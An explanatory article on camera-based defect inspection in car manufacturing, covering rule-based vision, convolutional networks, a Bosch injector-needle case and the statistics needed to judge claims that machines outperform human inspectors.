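# Camera-based defect inspection in car manufacturing: reported gains over human inspectors and what they show about AI

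## How a car factory checks its parts by eye and by camera

Camera-based defect inspection uses cameras and software to find faulty parts during manufacture. A defect is a departure from specification for which the factory should reject or repair the part, such as a split in a pressed panel, a bad weld, a speck of dust in the topcoat or a missing rubber plug. Workers in car plants have long done much of this checking by sight and touch, with some help from cameras whose software applies hand-written measurement rules. More recently, carmakers have begun to replace those rules with neural networks, programs that engineers fit to example images. Companies often report that the networks catch more defects than their human inspectors did, and people then cite those reports as evidence of what AI in general can do.

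### What inspectors look for, from press shop to shipping

Car factories inspect parts all along the production line. *A technology maturity assessment framework for Industry 5.0 machine vision systems* (Konstantinidis, 2023) reviewed 85 published works on car manufacturing and found 22 uses of cameras across 47 components.

Inspection begins in the press shop, where machines stamp body parts out of sheet metal. The metal can split or pick up an imprint, and sometimes a hole is missing. In *Open Stamped Parts Dataset*, a General Motors study, Antiles and Talathi (2024) describe inspectors taking sheets off the line and checking them one at a time for missing holes. There are so many holes, and some are so small, that inspectors can't check every sheet this way.

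In the body shop, robots weld the panels together. A car can have about 5,000 spot welds, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Audi makes a quantum leap in AI for quality*, and staff at Audi's Neckarsulm plant used to test a random selection of them with ultrasound. Welding also produces spatter, droplets of metal that can stick to the underbody and later damage a cable. Some of the "AI inspection" in this shop doesn't use a camera. Audi's software now checks spot welds using data from the welding machine, according to an interview with two of the company's specialists (Audi, 2021). Other welds need visual inspection. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021) describes exhaust systems from the supplier Faurecia on which a leak test covers all but four of the welds. For those four, the study distinguishes one acceptable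 appearance from five kinds of defect.

The next stage is paint, where the defects are tiny pinholes, craters, and dust or other debris caught in the coating. In assembly, inspectors mostly check whether each part is present, correct and properly fitted. *Application of machine vision and AI in general assembly manufacturing* (Hannula, 2026), a master's thesis written with the Finnish carmaker Valmet Automotive, describes several of these checks that people there still do by hand. They look for missing plugs in the underbody, because a missing plug would let water in, and they check the gap between neighbouring panels and whether the panels are level. At the end of the line, after a water test and before shipping, somebody checks the whole car again for scratches and dents. *Enhanced YOLO and Scanning Portal System for Vehicle Component Detection* gives an average of 10 to 15 minutes of skilled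 inspection per vehicle.

Sundaram and Zeid (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing*, draw on earlier research to divide an inspector's work into four steps: present the item, search it for flaws, decide whether any flaw puts it outside the specification, then accept or reject it. An inspector may fail at the second step by missing a scratch, or at the third by noticing it but wrongly judging it acceptable. Sundaram and Zeid also list factors that can affect the result, including lighting, temperature, eyesight, training and relations with management. A camera system has to carry out the same four steps, and the deciding needs as much engineering as the searching.

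### Rules written by engineers

Rule-based machine vision inspects camera images using rules written by engineers, without learning from examples. An engineer marks the region of the image to examine and specifies what to check for there, such as an edge, a patch of a certain size, or a match with a stored pattern. According to Hannula, this method suits jobs with consistent, well-defined features, such as reading a barcode or confirming that a part is present.

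Template matching shows how such a comparison works. Rito, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *In-Line Defect Detection on Painted Surfaces in Motion Using Template Matching*, used it to find craters of 1 to 3 mm on painted water-heater covers. Their software slides a small picture of a typical crater across the photograph. At each position it multiplies every pixel of the small picture by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products:

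c(u,v) = Σ f(x,y) · t(x−u, y−v)

Here f is the photograph, t the template, and (u,v) the template's position. A high sum suggests a match, but a bright spot can also produce one, so the method subtracts each picture's average brightness and divides by a measure of their contrast. The result always lies between −1 and +1, whatever the overall light level. The best match on one cover with a crater scored 0.86.

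Even so, Rito and colleagues found that the match value alone was not enough to tell reliably whether a defect was present. They added a small statistical model fitted to 81 labelled images, so their system uses both rules and learning.

The usual complaint about rule-based inspection is that it needs fixed conditions. Kim, Kim and Cho (2021), two of them engineers at the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, write in *Product Inspection Methodology via Deep Learning* that small changes in a product's position or in the lighting make simple rule-based methods fail, and that workers have to keep adjusting the settings. Audi gave similar reasons in 2018 for replacing the older crack-detection cameras in its presses. Staff had to reconfigure them for every new part, and lighting and surface finish regularly caused false detections.

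Rule-based inspection remains a sensible choice where position and light are controlled, and it costs less. In Hannula's designs for Valmet, the car stops within 15 to 25 mm of the same place each time, and rule-based cameras check the underbody plugs. Rule-based systems also measure the panel gaps. Trained networks are used for two tasks that are harder to describe in rules: finding scratches and dents, whose shapes nobody can list in advance, and telling the wheels of different car models apart by their spokes.

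### One image, from the lamp to the reject signal

Most trained networks in this field are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image to recognise patterns. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such system, which Bosch runs in series production to check fuel injector needles.

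Lighting comes first, because software cannot recover a flaw that the light does not show. With a lamp close to the camera's line of sight ("bright field"), sound metal looks bright. With a lamp at a low, grazing angle ("dark field"), a smooth surface stays nearly black, while a flaw scatters light into the lens and looks bright. The camera also needs enough pixels. In Hannula's formula, the number needed is the width of the view times the number of pixels that should cover the smallest flaw, divided by the size of that flaw. For a strip of car roof 1,100 mm wide, with three pixels on a 0.2 mm scratch, this gives 1,100 × 3 ÷ 0.2 = 16,500 pixels, so the Valmet design needs four cameras for the roof and 30 for the whole car.

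An injector needle is much smaller, but it is shiny and round, and some flaws show only from certain angles. So the Bosch station turns each needle a full circle in 20-degree steps. At each step, one camera photographs the shaft and another photographs the "seat", the region near the tip that contains the sealing line. This produces 36 images per needle. The software shrinks each shaft image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to the network.

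The network's basic operation is the one in template matching: slide, multiply, add. The arithmetic is easy to follow on a made-up example. Suppose a patch of dark-field image has a brightness of 2 wherever the surface is clean and 8 along a vertical scratch four pixels long. A 3×3 filter for bright vertical lines passes over it:

```
Image patch        Filter         Output
2 2 8 2 2 2       -1  2 -1       -18  36 -18   0
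2 2 8 2 2 2       -1  2 -1       -18  36 -18   0
2 2 8 2 2 2       -1  2 -1       -12  24 -12   0
2 2 8 2 2 2                       -6  12  -6   0
2 2 2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2 2 2
```

When the filter is centered on the scratch, each row contributes (−1 × 2) + (2 × 8) + (−1 × 2) = 12, and three rows make 36. On clean metal, each row contributes −2 + 4 − 2 = 0. One pixel to the left of the scratch, the sum is −18. The filter's numbers add up to zero, so raising every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the output, but doubling the light would double it. A long horizontal scratch would also give zero, which is one reason a network needs many filters.

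The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the output. A common way to shrink it is max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block:

```
36  0
24  0
```

These four numbers stay the same if the scratch moves one pixel to the left, but they swap columns if it moves one pixel to the right, so the tolerance for movement is limited. Further layers of filters then run over the shrunken maps and respond to combinations, such as a line that bends or a ring with a bright rim.

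The last layer turns these numbers into one score. In the made-up example, it might multiply each of the four by 0.1, add the results and subtract 4, which gives 2 for the scratched patch and −4 for a clean one. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), then converts any number z into a score between 0 and 1. The scratched patch scores 0.88 and the clean patch 0.02. The system marks an item as defective if its score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the scratched patch fails.

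A network of this kind, called a classifier, assigns one label to the whole image. Kim and colleagues recommend it for faults that affect the whole of a small part, such as a badly soldered pin. For a hair or a speck of dust, which takes up very little of the image, they recommend a detector, which also locates the flaw. Bosch uses both. A classifier labels each shaft image "Rotation OK" or "Rotation Bad", and the station rejects the needle if at least three of its 18 shaft images are labelled bad. On the seat images, a second network outlines suspected flaws and gives each one a type and a confidence score.

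The station checks the seat network's outlines against ten written rules, which Krishnaraj and Chopade took from existing quality standards. The AI finds the marks, but for the seat these rules still make much of the decision. One rule discards any mark no bigger than 8 by 8 pixels. Another accepts grinding marks of up to 40 by 30 pixels in a particular zone, and a third rejects the needle if a single image contains more than five of these otherwise acceptable marks. After applying the rules, the station signals OK or NOK ("not OK").

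### Counting hits and mistakes

Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the finished system on 380 needles that were not used in training. Bosch had already sorted these needles into good and defective using its normal quality procedure.

| | System rejects | System passes |
|---|---|---|
| 104 defective needles | 104 | 0 |
| 276 good needles | 30 | 246 |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that an inspector or system flags. In this test it was 104 out of 104, so there were no escapes, which are defective items that pass. False rejects are good items that the system flags. The test had 30 among 276 good items, a false reject rate of 10.9%.

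With the ten rules switched off and the networks unchanged, the system still detected 100% of the defects but rejected 159 of the good needles, or 57.6%. A factory that looked only at the detection rate could not tell the two systems apart. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both the detection rate and the share of good parts rejected, and the rarity of defects also makes systems harder to judge.

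Detection rates for the same equipment can also differ considerably depending on whether they are counted per flaw, per image or per part. In a separate test on single images, the seat network found only 37% of the individual flaws that people had marked. The full system still caught every defective needle, because it photographs each needle from 18 angles and needs only one good view of one serious flaw.

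### Training, and the shortage of bad parts

In a real network, training sets the filters; nobody enters them by hand. Quality engineers first agree on how to define each type of defect and label a set of images good or bad. The software then runs images through the network, compares each score with the label, and adjusts every number in the filters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over all the training images. Some images are kept out of training for a held-out test, which shows how the network performs on images it has not been fitted to.

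Bosch had 7,933 images for the shaft network, each from a different needle. Of these, 7,479 were good and 454 were bad. A network could reach 94% accuracy on them by calling every image good, so Krishnaraj and Chopade weighted a mistake on a bad image about sixteen times as heavily as a mistake on a good one. In the held-out test, the network caught all 46 bad images and wrongly flagged three of the 749 good ones.

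By the standards of the field, 454 images of defective parts is plenty, because a factory that works properly makes few defects and some kinds hardly ever occur. Bosch had 1,099 images of one type of defect in the needle's seat and 27 of another. Audi gathered several million images from presses at its own and Volkswagen's plants, and its team marked the cracks pixel by pixel. Antiles and Talathi put the chance of a missing hole at under 1%, and none of the real sheets they recorded for their test set was missing a hole.

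To get around this, the researchers digitally painted over about a tenth of the holes in the real photographs, 665 in all, and produced thousands more pictures of the part with a video-game engine. A missing hole looks like plain metal and has no features for a network to learn, so they trained theirs to find the holes that are present and identified the missing ones from a list of where holes should be. Because the painted-over holes are imitation defects, a network's results on them are only indirect evidence of how it would handle a real punching fault.

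Anomaly detection needs no defect images. The software learns what good parts look like and flags whatever differs. One common method runs pictures of good parts through a network already trained for another purpose and stores the resulting numbers. It does the same with a picture of each new part and measures the distance from its numbers to the nearest stored set. In the scratch example above, every clean patch gives four zeros after pooling, while the scratched patch gives 36, 0, 24 and 0. The straight-line distance between them is √(36² + 24²), or about 43. An engineer who had seen only clean patches could set the threshold at, say, 10 and still catch the scratch.

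This is useful in a car plant, where a new model brings new parts and nobody yet knows what defects they will have. Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, point out that new kinds of defect can appear during production, and that a network trained once on a fixed set of images may fail to recognise them. The drawback is that an anomaly detector can also flag harmless differences, such as a fingerprint or a polishing mark. Krishnaraj and Chopade cite a study that added a second filter after an anomaly detector to remove such false alarms. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that were right, rose from 46% to 78%.

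### Reading paint from reflected stripes

Car paint is hard to inspect with an ordinary camera because it reflects its surroundings, so a photograph of a glossy door mostly shows the factory. Deflectometry uses this reflection to find defects. A screen shows a pattern of stripes, and a camera records how they appear in the paint. The stripes look smooth on a sound surface, but a bump or crater bends them.

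People do the same thing by instinct when they walk around a car they might buy and watch how reflections slide over the panels. Burke, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *Deflectometry for specular surfaces*, estimate that even an untrained observer can notice slope changes of around a milliradian, about 0.06 of a degree, in this way. The geometry makes small tilts easier to see because the reflected ray turns by twice the angle of the tilt, and the reflection shifts more the further away the screen is. With the screen a metre away, a tilt of one milliradian moves the reflected point by roughly 2 mm.

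To measure the shift, the software has to match each camera pixel to the point on the screen whose light it recorded. The screen shows a short series of patterns, so that each point on it goes through its own sequence of greys. The software uses the sequence recorded at each pixel to find the matching point, then calculates the slope of the paint from that point's position.

Deflectometry measures slope and suits shiny surfaces, whereas projecting stripes onto an object measures position and suits dull ones. Trade articles, including Vision Systems Design's *Porsche Adds AI-Enabled Robotic Paint Inspection System* (2025), tend to describe patterns projected onto the car, but Burke and colleagues warn newcomers against picturing deflectometry this way. Because it measures slope, deflectometry is extremely sensitive to small, sharp irregularities, sometimes too sensitive, and rather poor at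 detecting gradual errors in the shape of a whole panel.

The method also has practical limits. A bulging surface reflects the screen as a very small image, so each picture covers only a little of the car, and Porsche's robots take about 100,000 images per body. *An Automatic Surface Defect Inspection System for Automobiles Using Machine Vision Methods* mentions a deflectometry tunnel at a Mercedes-Benz plant that keeps up with a line allowing about 30 seconds per car. Nash, in *AI + I = Enhanced Automotive Surface Inspection*, quotes a supplier's figure of 40 to 50 microns for the smallest detectable flaw, but adds that the equipment cannot inspect panel edges or the last few millimetres beside a door, so people still check those. The equipment can also be hard to install, because the lamp and camera must be positioned so that light reflects off the paint into the camera. Rito and colleagues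 cited this difficulty when they chose dark-field lighting for a moving line with little room.

Deflectometry maps where the surface bends, without using machine learning. At Porsche, a trained network then sorts the distortions into pinholes, craters and dust, and employees make the repairs by hand.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

All the inspection systems described so far are narrow. Their makers built and tested each one for a single bounded task, and it has no use outside that task unless somebody retrains it. Bosch's shaft network takes in a small picture of an injector needle, shot from one camera position under one lamp, and labels it "Rotation OK" or "Rotation Bad". The engineers trained it on 6,346 pictures of such needles. It would give a photograph of a car door one of the same two labels.

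General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, take text as input, and multimodal models also take images. Their output is usually free text, such as a recipe, a computer program or an opinion on a photograph. Developers train them on a vast, mixed collection of writing, often with pictures, and then tune them to follow instructions. A user can show a multimodal model a picture of an injector needle and ask whether the shaft is bent, and it will reply even if its developers never thought about injector needles. Testing is needed to find out whether such replies are accurate.

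Narrow AI systems often reuse parts of broader ones. Krishnaraj and Chopade began with a network that others had trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They kept most of its filters unchanged and trained only the last block and a new two-way output. Filters that respond to edges in ordinary photographs evidently respond to edges on steel too. The finished network is still narrow, because it can no longer name the objects in those photographs.

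Carmakers' specialists have described their systems in similarly modest terms. In the 2021 interview, one of the two experts at Audi said that AI today means "running a very fast statistical evaluation", and the other said that a person selects the data and determines what the AI will learn. This is a fair account of a crack detector but fits a chatbot much less well, because nobody chooses in advance the particular tasks that users will bring to a chatbot.

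## What a gain in detection rate can mean

Companies often sum up an inspection system's advantage over people in one percentage. A common version, "90% better than people", comes from a consultancy's estimate. The phrase doesn't specify what improved by 90% or how well people did before, and the size of the gain depends heavily on both.

### Ways to read "90% better"

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* gives 80% as the industry average for the share of defective parts that human inspectors catch. At that rate, 20% escape. A claim that a camera improves detection by 90% could mean that it cuts those escapes by 90%, so that only 2% of defective parts escape and the detection rate is 98%. It could also mean that the camera's detection rate is 90%, a gain of 10 percentage points. It can't mean that the detection rate rises by 90% of its old value, because the new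 rate would be 80 × 1.9 = 152%.

| What "90%" refers to | Camera's rate if people catch 80% | Camera's rate if people catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes fall by 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Detection rate rises by 90% of its old value | 152% (impossible) | 95% |
| Detection rate reaches 90% | 90% | 90% |

If human inspectors catch 50% of defective parts, cutting escapes by 90% and raising detections by 90% both bring the detection rate to 95%, because the inspectors miss as many defective parts as they catch. A 50% rate is realistic. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (Blondheim, 2021) cites research in which people caught between 50% and 80% of defective machined products.

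The relative gain in a detection rate has a ceiling because no rate can exceed 100%. The new rate divided by the old one can therefore be at most 1 divided by the old one. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* (Chao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works out this limit for disease, and the same arithmetic applies to defects. If human inspectors catch 80% of defects, the rate can rise by at most 25% in relative terms. A relative rise of 90% is possible only if they catch less than about 53%.

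Chao and colleagues advise giving the absolute difference alongside any ratio. Reports on inspection should also state how many faulty parts leave the station undetected, because raising the detection rate from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but halves that number.

### Stricter or better?

An inspector can raise the detection rate by becoming stricter, but will also reject more good parts. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, separates a change in strictness from an improvement in telling good parts from bad.

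In this theory, each part gives the inspector some amount of evidence that it is defective, which is a network's score or a person's impression. The amount varies from part to part, since a real scratch may be faint and a harmless polishing mark may look like a scratch. In the simplest version, the evidence from good parts forms a bell curve, and the evidence from defective parts forms another of the same width, further up the scale but overlapping the first. The inspector rejects every part whose evidence is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of the defective curve above the threshold, and the false reject rate is the share of the good curve above it.

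Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false reject rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 98% gives about 2. Spreadsheets have this function built in.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people taking a memory test, and the comparison applies equally well to inspection. One has a detection rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. The other has a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%, so d′ is 2 − 0 = 2. They are equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart, but the second is more willing to say yes.

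For a real case, take the inspectors in See's experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, who rejected 85% of defective parts and 35% of acceptable ones. Their d′ is 1.04 − (−0.39), or about 1.42. (These are group averages, so the figure describes any one inspector only roughly.) If they changed nothing except their threshold, the theory predicts these results:

| Detection rate | False reject rate |
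|---|---|
| 70% | 18% |
| 85% | 35% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% |

So a camera that detected 95% of the defects and rejected 59% of the good parts would have a detection rate ten points higher than these inspectors and miss two-thirds fewer defects, but it would be no better at separating good parts from bad. If it reached 95% with false rejects still at 35%, its d′ would be about 2.03, a real improvement. A camera can even separate parts better than the inspectors while detecting fewer defects. With 80% detection and 5% false rejects, its d′ is about 2.5.

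The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) points out that misses can let faulty products leave the factory, while false alarms add to production costs and waste. An inspector's threshold can also drift unintentionally. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, write that this is usually because their threshold changes, while their ability to see the flaws does not decline. A camera's threshold stays where the engineers set it, so a comparison made at the end of a shift may favor the camera for this reason alone.

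A test that uses only defective parts can't separate strictness from skill, because an inspector who rejected every part would score 100%. Wixted calls the equivalent error in psychology "surprisingly common".

In the Bosch test of injector needles, by contrast, the ten written rules cut false rejects from 57.6% to 10.9% while the detection rate stayed at 100%, so discrimination improved. A rate of 100% has no finite z, so Wixted recommends a standard correction that replaces it with (N − 0.5) ÷ N, where N is the number of defective items. For Bosch's 104 defective needles this gives 99.5%, and d′ is then about 2.4 without the rules and 3.8 with them. Both values are rough because they depend on the correction.

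The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect and note that it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. It is easy to test for a network, because the network gives every part a score. Engineers can plot the detection rate against the false reject rate at every threshold, which produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and a d′ of 1.42 corresponds to about 0.84. To draw an ROC curve for human inspectors, researchers have to ask the inspectors how confident they are about each part.

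Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection*, used this area to judge networks that check printed logos on Philips shavers, partly because it doesn't depend on how rare the defects are. That makes it good for comparing networks, but a factory has to run at one threshold, and much of the curve may lie at false reject rates too high for any production line.

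### When defects are rare

Suppose a plant makes 100,000 parts and 100 of them are defective, a base rate of 0.1%. A camera with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false reject rate would have a d′ of about 4.7, far above that of the inspectors at Sandia. It would catch 99 of the 100 defective parts. It would also reject 1% of the 99,900 good parts, or 999 parts, so only about one in eleven rejected parts would be defective.

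The same camera's rejects would be genuine far more often in die casting, an industry for which Blondheim cites a median scrap rate of 8%. At that rate, 100,000 castings would include 8,000 bad ones. The camera would reject 7,920 of them along with 920 good castings, so nearly nine in ten rejects would be genuine. As a rule of thumb, false alarms outnumber real finds when the false reject rate is higher than the base rate of defects, even if the camera misses almost nothing.

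Accuracy, the share of all parts that the system judges correctly, is a poor guide when defects are rare. In the 0.1% example, the camera judges 99,000 parts correctly, for an accuracy of 99.0%. Passing every part without inspection would score 99.9%. Blondheim suggests comparing costs instead. A system pays for itself only if it reduces the plant's total scrap cost by more than it costs to run. That scrap cost includes the good parts the system wrongly rejects and the work wasted on the bad parts it lets through.

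Workers who see mostly false alarms may start putting rejected parts through again. Steiner, Lu and Mackay (2016), in *Assessing binary measurement systems and inspection protocols utilizing follow-up data*, have seen this in the electronics and automotive industries. Operators re-inspect a part that fails, ship it if it passes the second time, and never re-inspect a part that passed. In the paper's example, which uses invented but realistic data, more than half of the parts that failed once were good.

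Re-inspection changes both error rates. If the camera in the 0.1% example made its mistakes independently each time, rejecting only parts that fail twice would cut the false rejects from 999 to about 10. The camera would catch 98 of the defective parts and miss two instead of one. Steiner and colleagues likewise find that the share of defective parts among those shipped roughly doubles. A plant that reports its detection rate should therefore specify whether the rate is for the first inspection alone or includes any re-inspection.

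A camera's errors on repeated inspections of the same part are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes a fingerprint for a scratch, it will probably do so again under the same lamp. Danila, Steiner and Mackay (2012) note widespread criticism of the independence assumption in *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates* and propose a model in which some parts are harder to judge than others.

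### Tests without a single miss

Bosch's system missed none of the 104 defective needles, but a system that misses one defective needle in a hundred could easily do as well on a test of that size. Interpreting the result therefore requires estimating how high the true escape rate could be before zero misses would be surprising.

If the true escape rate is p, the chance of catching n defective parts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials:

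p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 104 needles the limit is 2.8%. For more than about 30 parts, the "rule of three" approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of parts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Here it gives 2.9%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. The Bosch result is thus compatible with a detection rate from about 97% to 100%.

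Only defective parts count towards n. The 276 good needles in the test cannot be used to estimate the escape rate, and 36 photographs of one needle are not 36 independent trials. To support a claim of 99% detection, a company needs to test about 300 defective parts and miss none. For 99.9% it needs about 3,000, and if one part in a thousand is defective, it would have to make about three million parts to collect them. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of defect in the test, and a new kind could have a much higher escape rate.

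Small samples are also a problem when the camera misses some defects. A camera that catches 45 of 50 defective parts has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. That range includes the 80% we assumed for human inspectors, so the apparent ten-point gain could be due to chance.

### Parts that nobody rechecks

Laboratory checks take time, and a plant may have little reason to check parts that passed. If it rechecks only the rejects, it learns how many were really defective but not how many defective parts the camera missed, so it can't calculate a detection rate. A rate calculated from the rechecked parts alone would be 100%, because the camera caught every defective part among them.

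Doctors have the same problem, since they seldom perform a biopsy on a patient whose scan looked normal. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the usual direction of the error: the test appears to catch more disease than it does, and also to raise more false alarms. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example that carries over to a factory if we replace the scan with a camera and the biopsy with a laboratory check:

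| | Camera rejects | Camera passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parts inspected | 100 | 400 |
| Parts the laboratory checks | 75 | 40 |
| Defective parts it finds | 50 | 5 |

Among the parts the laboratory checked, the camera caught 50 of 55 defective ones, or 91%. But the laboratory checked three-quarters of the 100 rejected parts and only a tenth of the 400 that passed. Two-thirds of the checked rejects were defective, as were one-eighth of the checked parts that passed. Applying those shares to all 500 parts gives about 67 defective parts rejected and 50 passed. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the false reject rate falls from 42% to 9%.

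The correction works only if the laboratory finds a reasonable number of escapes. In this example, the corrected rate would have been 77% if the laboratory had found two defective parts among the 40, and 87% if it had found one. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few misses, as there are with a good inspection system. A random sample of passed parts is still worth checking, but it has to be large.

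A plant can also know about its escapes but not its false rejects. Steiner and colleagues consider a plant where every shipped part goes through a reliable final test but nobody examines the scrap. They show that the plant can estimate both error rates by reinspecting a random sample of the rejected parts, even with the same imperfect equipment, as long as errors in repeated inspections are independent.

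The detection rates of people and a camera can be compared without checking any passed parts. If both inspect the same parts, and a laboratory checks everything that either of them rejects, the number of confirmed defects each one found gives the ratio of their detection rates, because the unknown total number of defects cancels out. Suppose people found 100 and the camera found 190. The camera's detection rate is then 1.9 times the human one. Since the camera can't have caught more than 100% of the defects, the inspectors caught at most about 53%. The ratio is unreliable if the people worked one month and the camera the next, because the second month may have produced more bad parts.

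### When human labels serve as the truth

A laboratory can cut open a weld to check for defects, but for many surface flaws the only reference is a person's judgment. In those cases, human inspectors label the test images, so the detection rate measures how often the system agrees with them.

Suppose inspectors label 1,000 parts, 100 of them defective, and catch 80 of the defective parts without rejecting any good ones. A perfect camera would flag all 100 defective parts. Measured against the inspectors' labels, its detection rate would be 100%, but the 20 defects they missed would count as false rejects. A camera that copied the inspectors, mistakes included, would get a perfect score on both measures and so appear better. The inspectors would also have a detection rate of 100%, so nobody could use these labels to show a gain over them. Some of the 30 "false" rejects in the Bosch test could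 likewise be flaws that the company's normal quality procedure missed.

The overlooked defects also make the training data less accurate. Blondheim warns that up to half of the defective parts in a plant's records may be labeled "acceptable", and that a pass-or-fail label doesn't record the size of the flaw. If the limit for a pore is 2 mm, a casting with a 1.9 mm pore passes and one with a 2.1 mm pore is scrapped, though the two look almost the same.

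How much labellers disagree depends on their expertise. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of damage to structures such as bridges, reports that non-experts disagreed mainly about whether a defect was present, and that majority voting could not make up for their lack of expertise. According to *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), industrial experts may agree that a defect exists and where it is but still draw its outline differently. This difference matters when a test scores a network by how closely its outline matches the label, but much less when the station only has to accept or reject the part.

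A common remedy for labelling errors is to recheck the labels that differ from the network's predictions. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes doing this for used gearbox parts, then reviewing the borderline cases too. This corrects many errors, but the rechecking is selective, so a defect that both the labeller and the network missed with high confidence would never be reviewed.

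Researchers can sometimes prove that a network is more accurate than its labellers without knowing the correct labels. The proof in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) relies on the fact that people who often disagree can't all be right. Labellers' average accuracy can be no higher than the square root of their average agreement, counting each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Suppose three inspectors agree with one another on 81% of parts. The average over all nine pairings is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 9 = 0.873, so their average accuracy is at most √0.873, or 93.5%. The network's accuracy must be at least as high as its agreement with the majority label. If it matches the majority on 95% of a large enough set of parts, it is more accurate than the average inspector.

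The proof makes two assumptions, and the one about the network is hard to accept for car parts. In a pass-or-fail task, the network must be right more than half the time on the parts that most inspectors got wrong. A network trained on those inspectors' labels may well have learned to overlook the same faint scratches. Another problem is that the method measures accuracy, so on a line with few defects, nearly all of the agreement would come from good parts.

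Without such assumptions, one label per part is not enough. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that a single noisy label per item generally can't determine a system's accuracy when the labellers' reliability is unknown, and recommends repeated labels or a ruling by experts. For castings, Blondheim would want an X-ray of every part.

### The figures a complete claim needs

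*Assessing Binary Measurement Systems* lists the usual targets of an assessment as the chance of passing a bad unit, the chance of failing a good one, and the share of units that are good. A claim that a camera beats human inspectors needs those figures for both sides, and some details of the test:

- the detection rate and false reject rate of the camera, at the threshold the plant actually uses
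- the same two rates for the inspectors, on the same parts and with the usual time per part
- the base rate on the production line, and in the test if it was different
- the number of defective and good parts tested, with a confidence interval for each rate
- what counts as one item (a flaw, an image or a whole part), and whether the result includes a second inspection
- who or what decided which parts were truly defective, and how many of the passed parts they checked

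## Experiments with human inspectors, alone and against machines

Researchers have studied human inspectors since the early 20th century, mostly without a machine for comparison. Tests in which people and a trained network judge the same items are much rarer, and most involve products other than cars.

### The Sandia experiment

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry. All of them had inspected parts routinely for at least a year. They examined foil tabs, which go into weapon components that are critical for both detonation and safety. Each inspector trained until they reached 90% accuracy, then inspected 100 tabs, spending about a minute on each. They looked for eight kinds of defect, including tears, creases, fingerprints and misplaced foil. For every tab, they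 decided whether it was defective, listed the defects and rated their confidence, thinking aloud as they worked.

See points out that the inspectors' 85% detection rate is not much better than the industry average, and that their 35% false reject rate is unusually high. If a plant made 1,000 tabs and 10 were bad, inspectors with these rates would catch eight or nine of the bad ones and scrap about 347 good ones. Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts have good reason to be strict, but a car plant could hardly afford to scrap so many good parts.

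Accuracy also varied widely around the average, from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others in the preliminary results. If the test had included more of the hard types, the same inspectors would have had a much lower detection rate, and a camera with a fixed score would have looked better by comparison.

See also tested whether second opinions could improve overall accuracy. Each inspector examined 40 more tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence, bringing each inspector's total to 140. Partway through the project, See thought this might help, but the full data showed that second opinions were neither effective nor efficient.

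One likely reason is that the same tabs puzzle both inspectors. If each judges 60% of the 40 doubtful tabs correctly, the second opinions take another 40 minutes, but the number of correct decisions stays at 24. Also, an inspector who misses a tear has no reason to feel unsure, so that tab doesn't get a second look.

### Where "20% to 30%" comes from

The error rate usually cited for human inspectors is 20% to 30%. See and colleagues, a panel that included Colin Drury, credit it to a 1975 book by Drury and Fox. See's 2012 literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, *Visual inspection*, found that such rates had been common in research since the 1950s, so the figure doesn't rest on one book. But it is half a century old, and later papers that only cite it add no new measurements.

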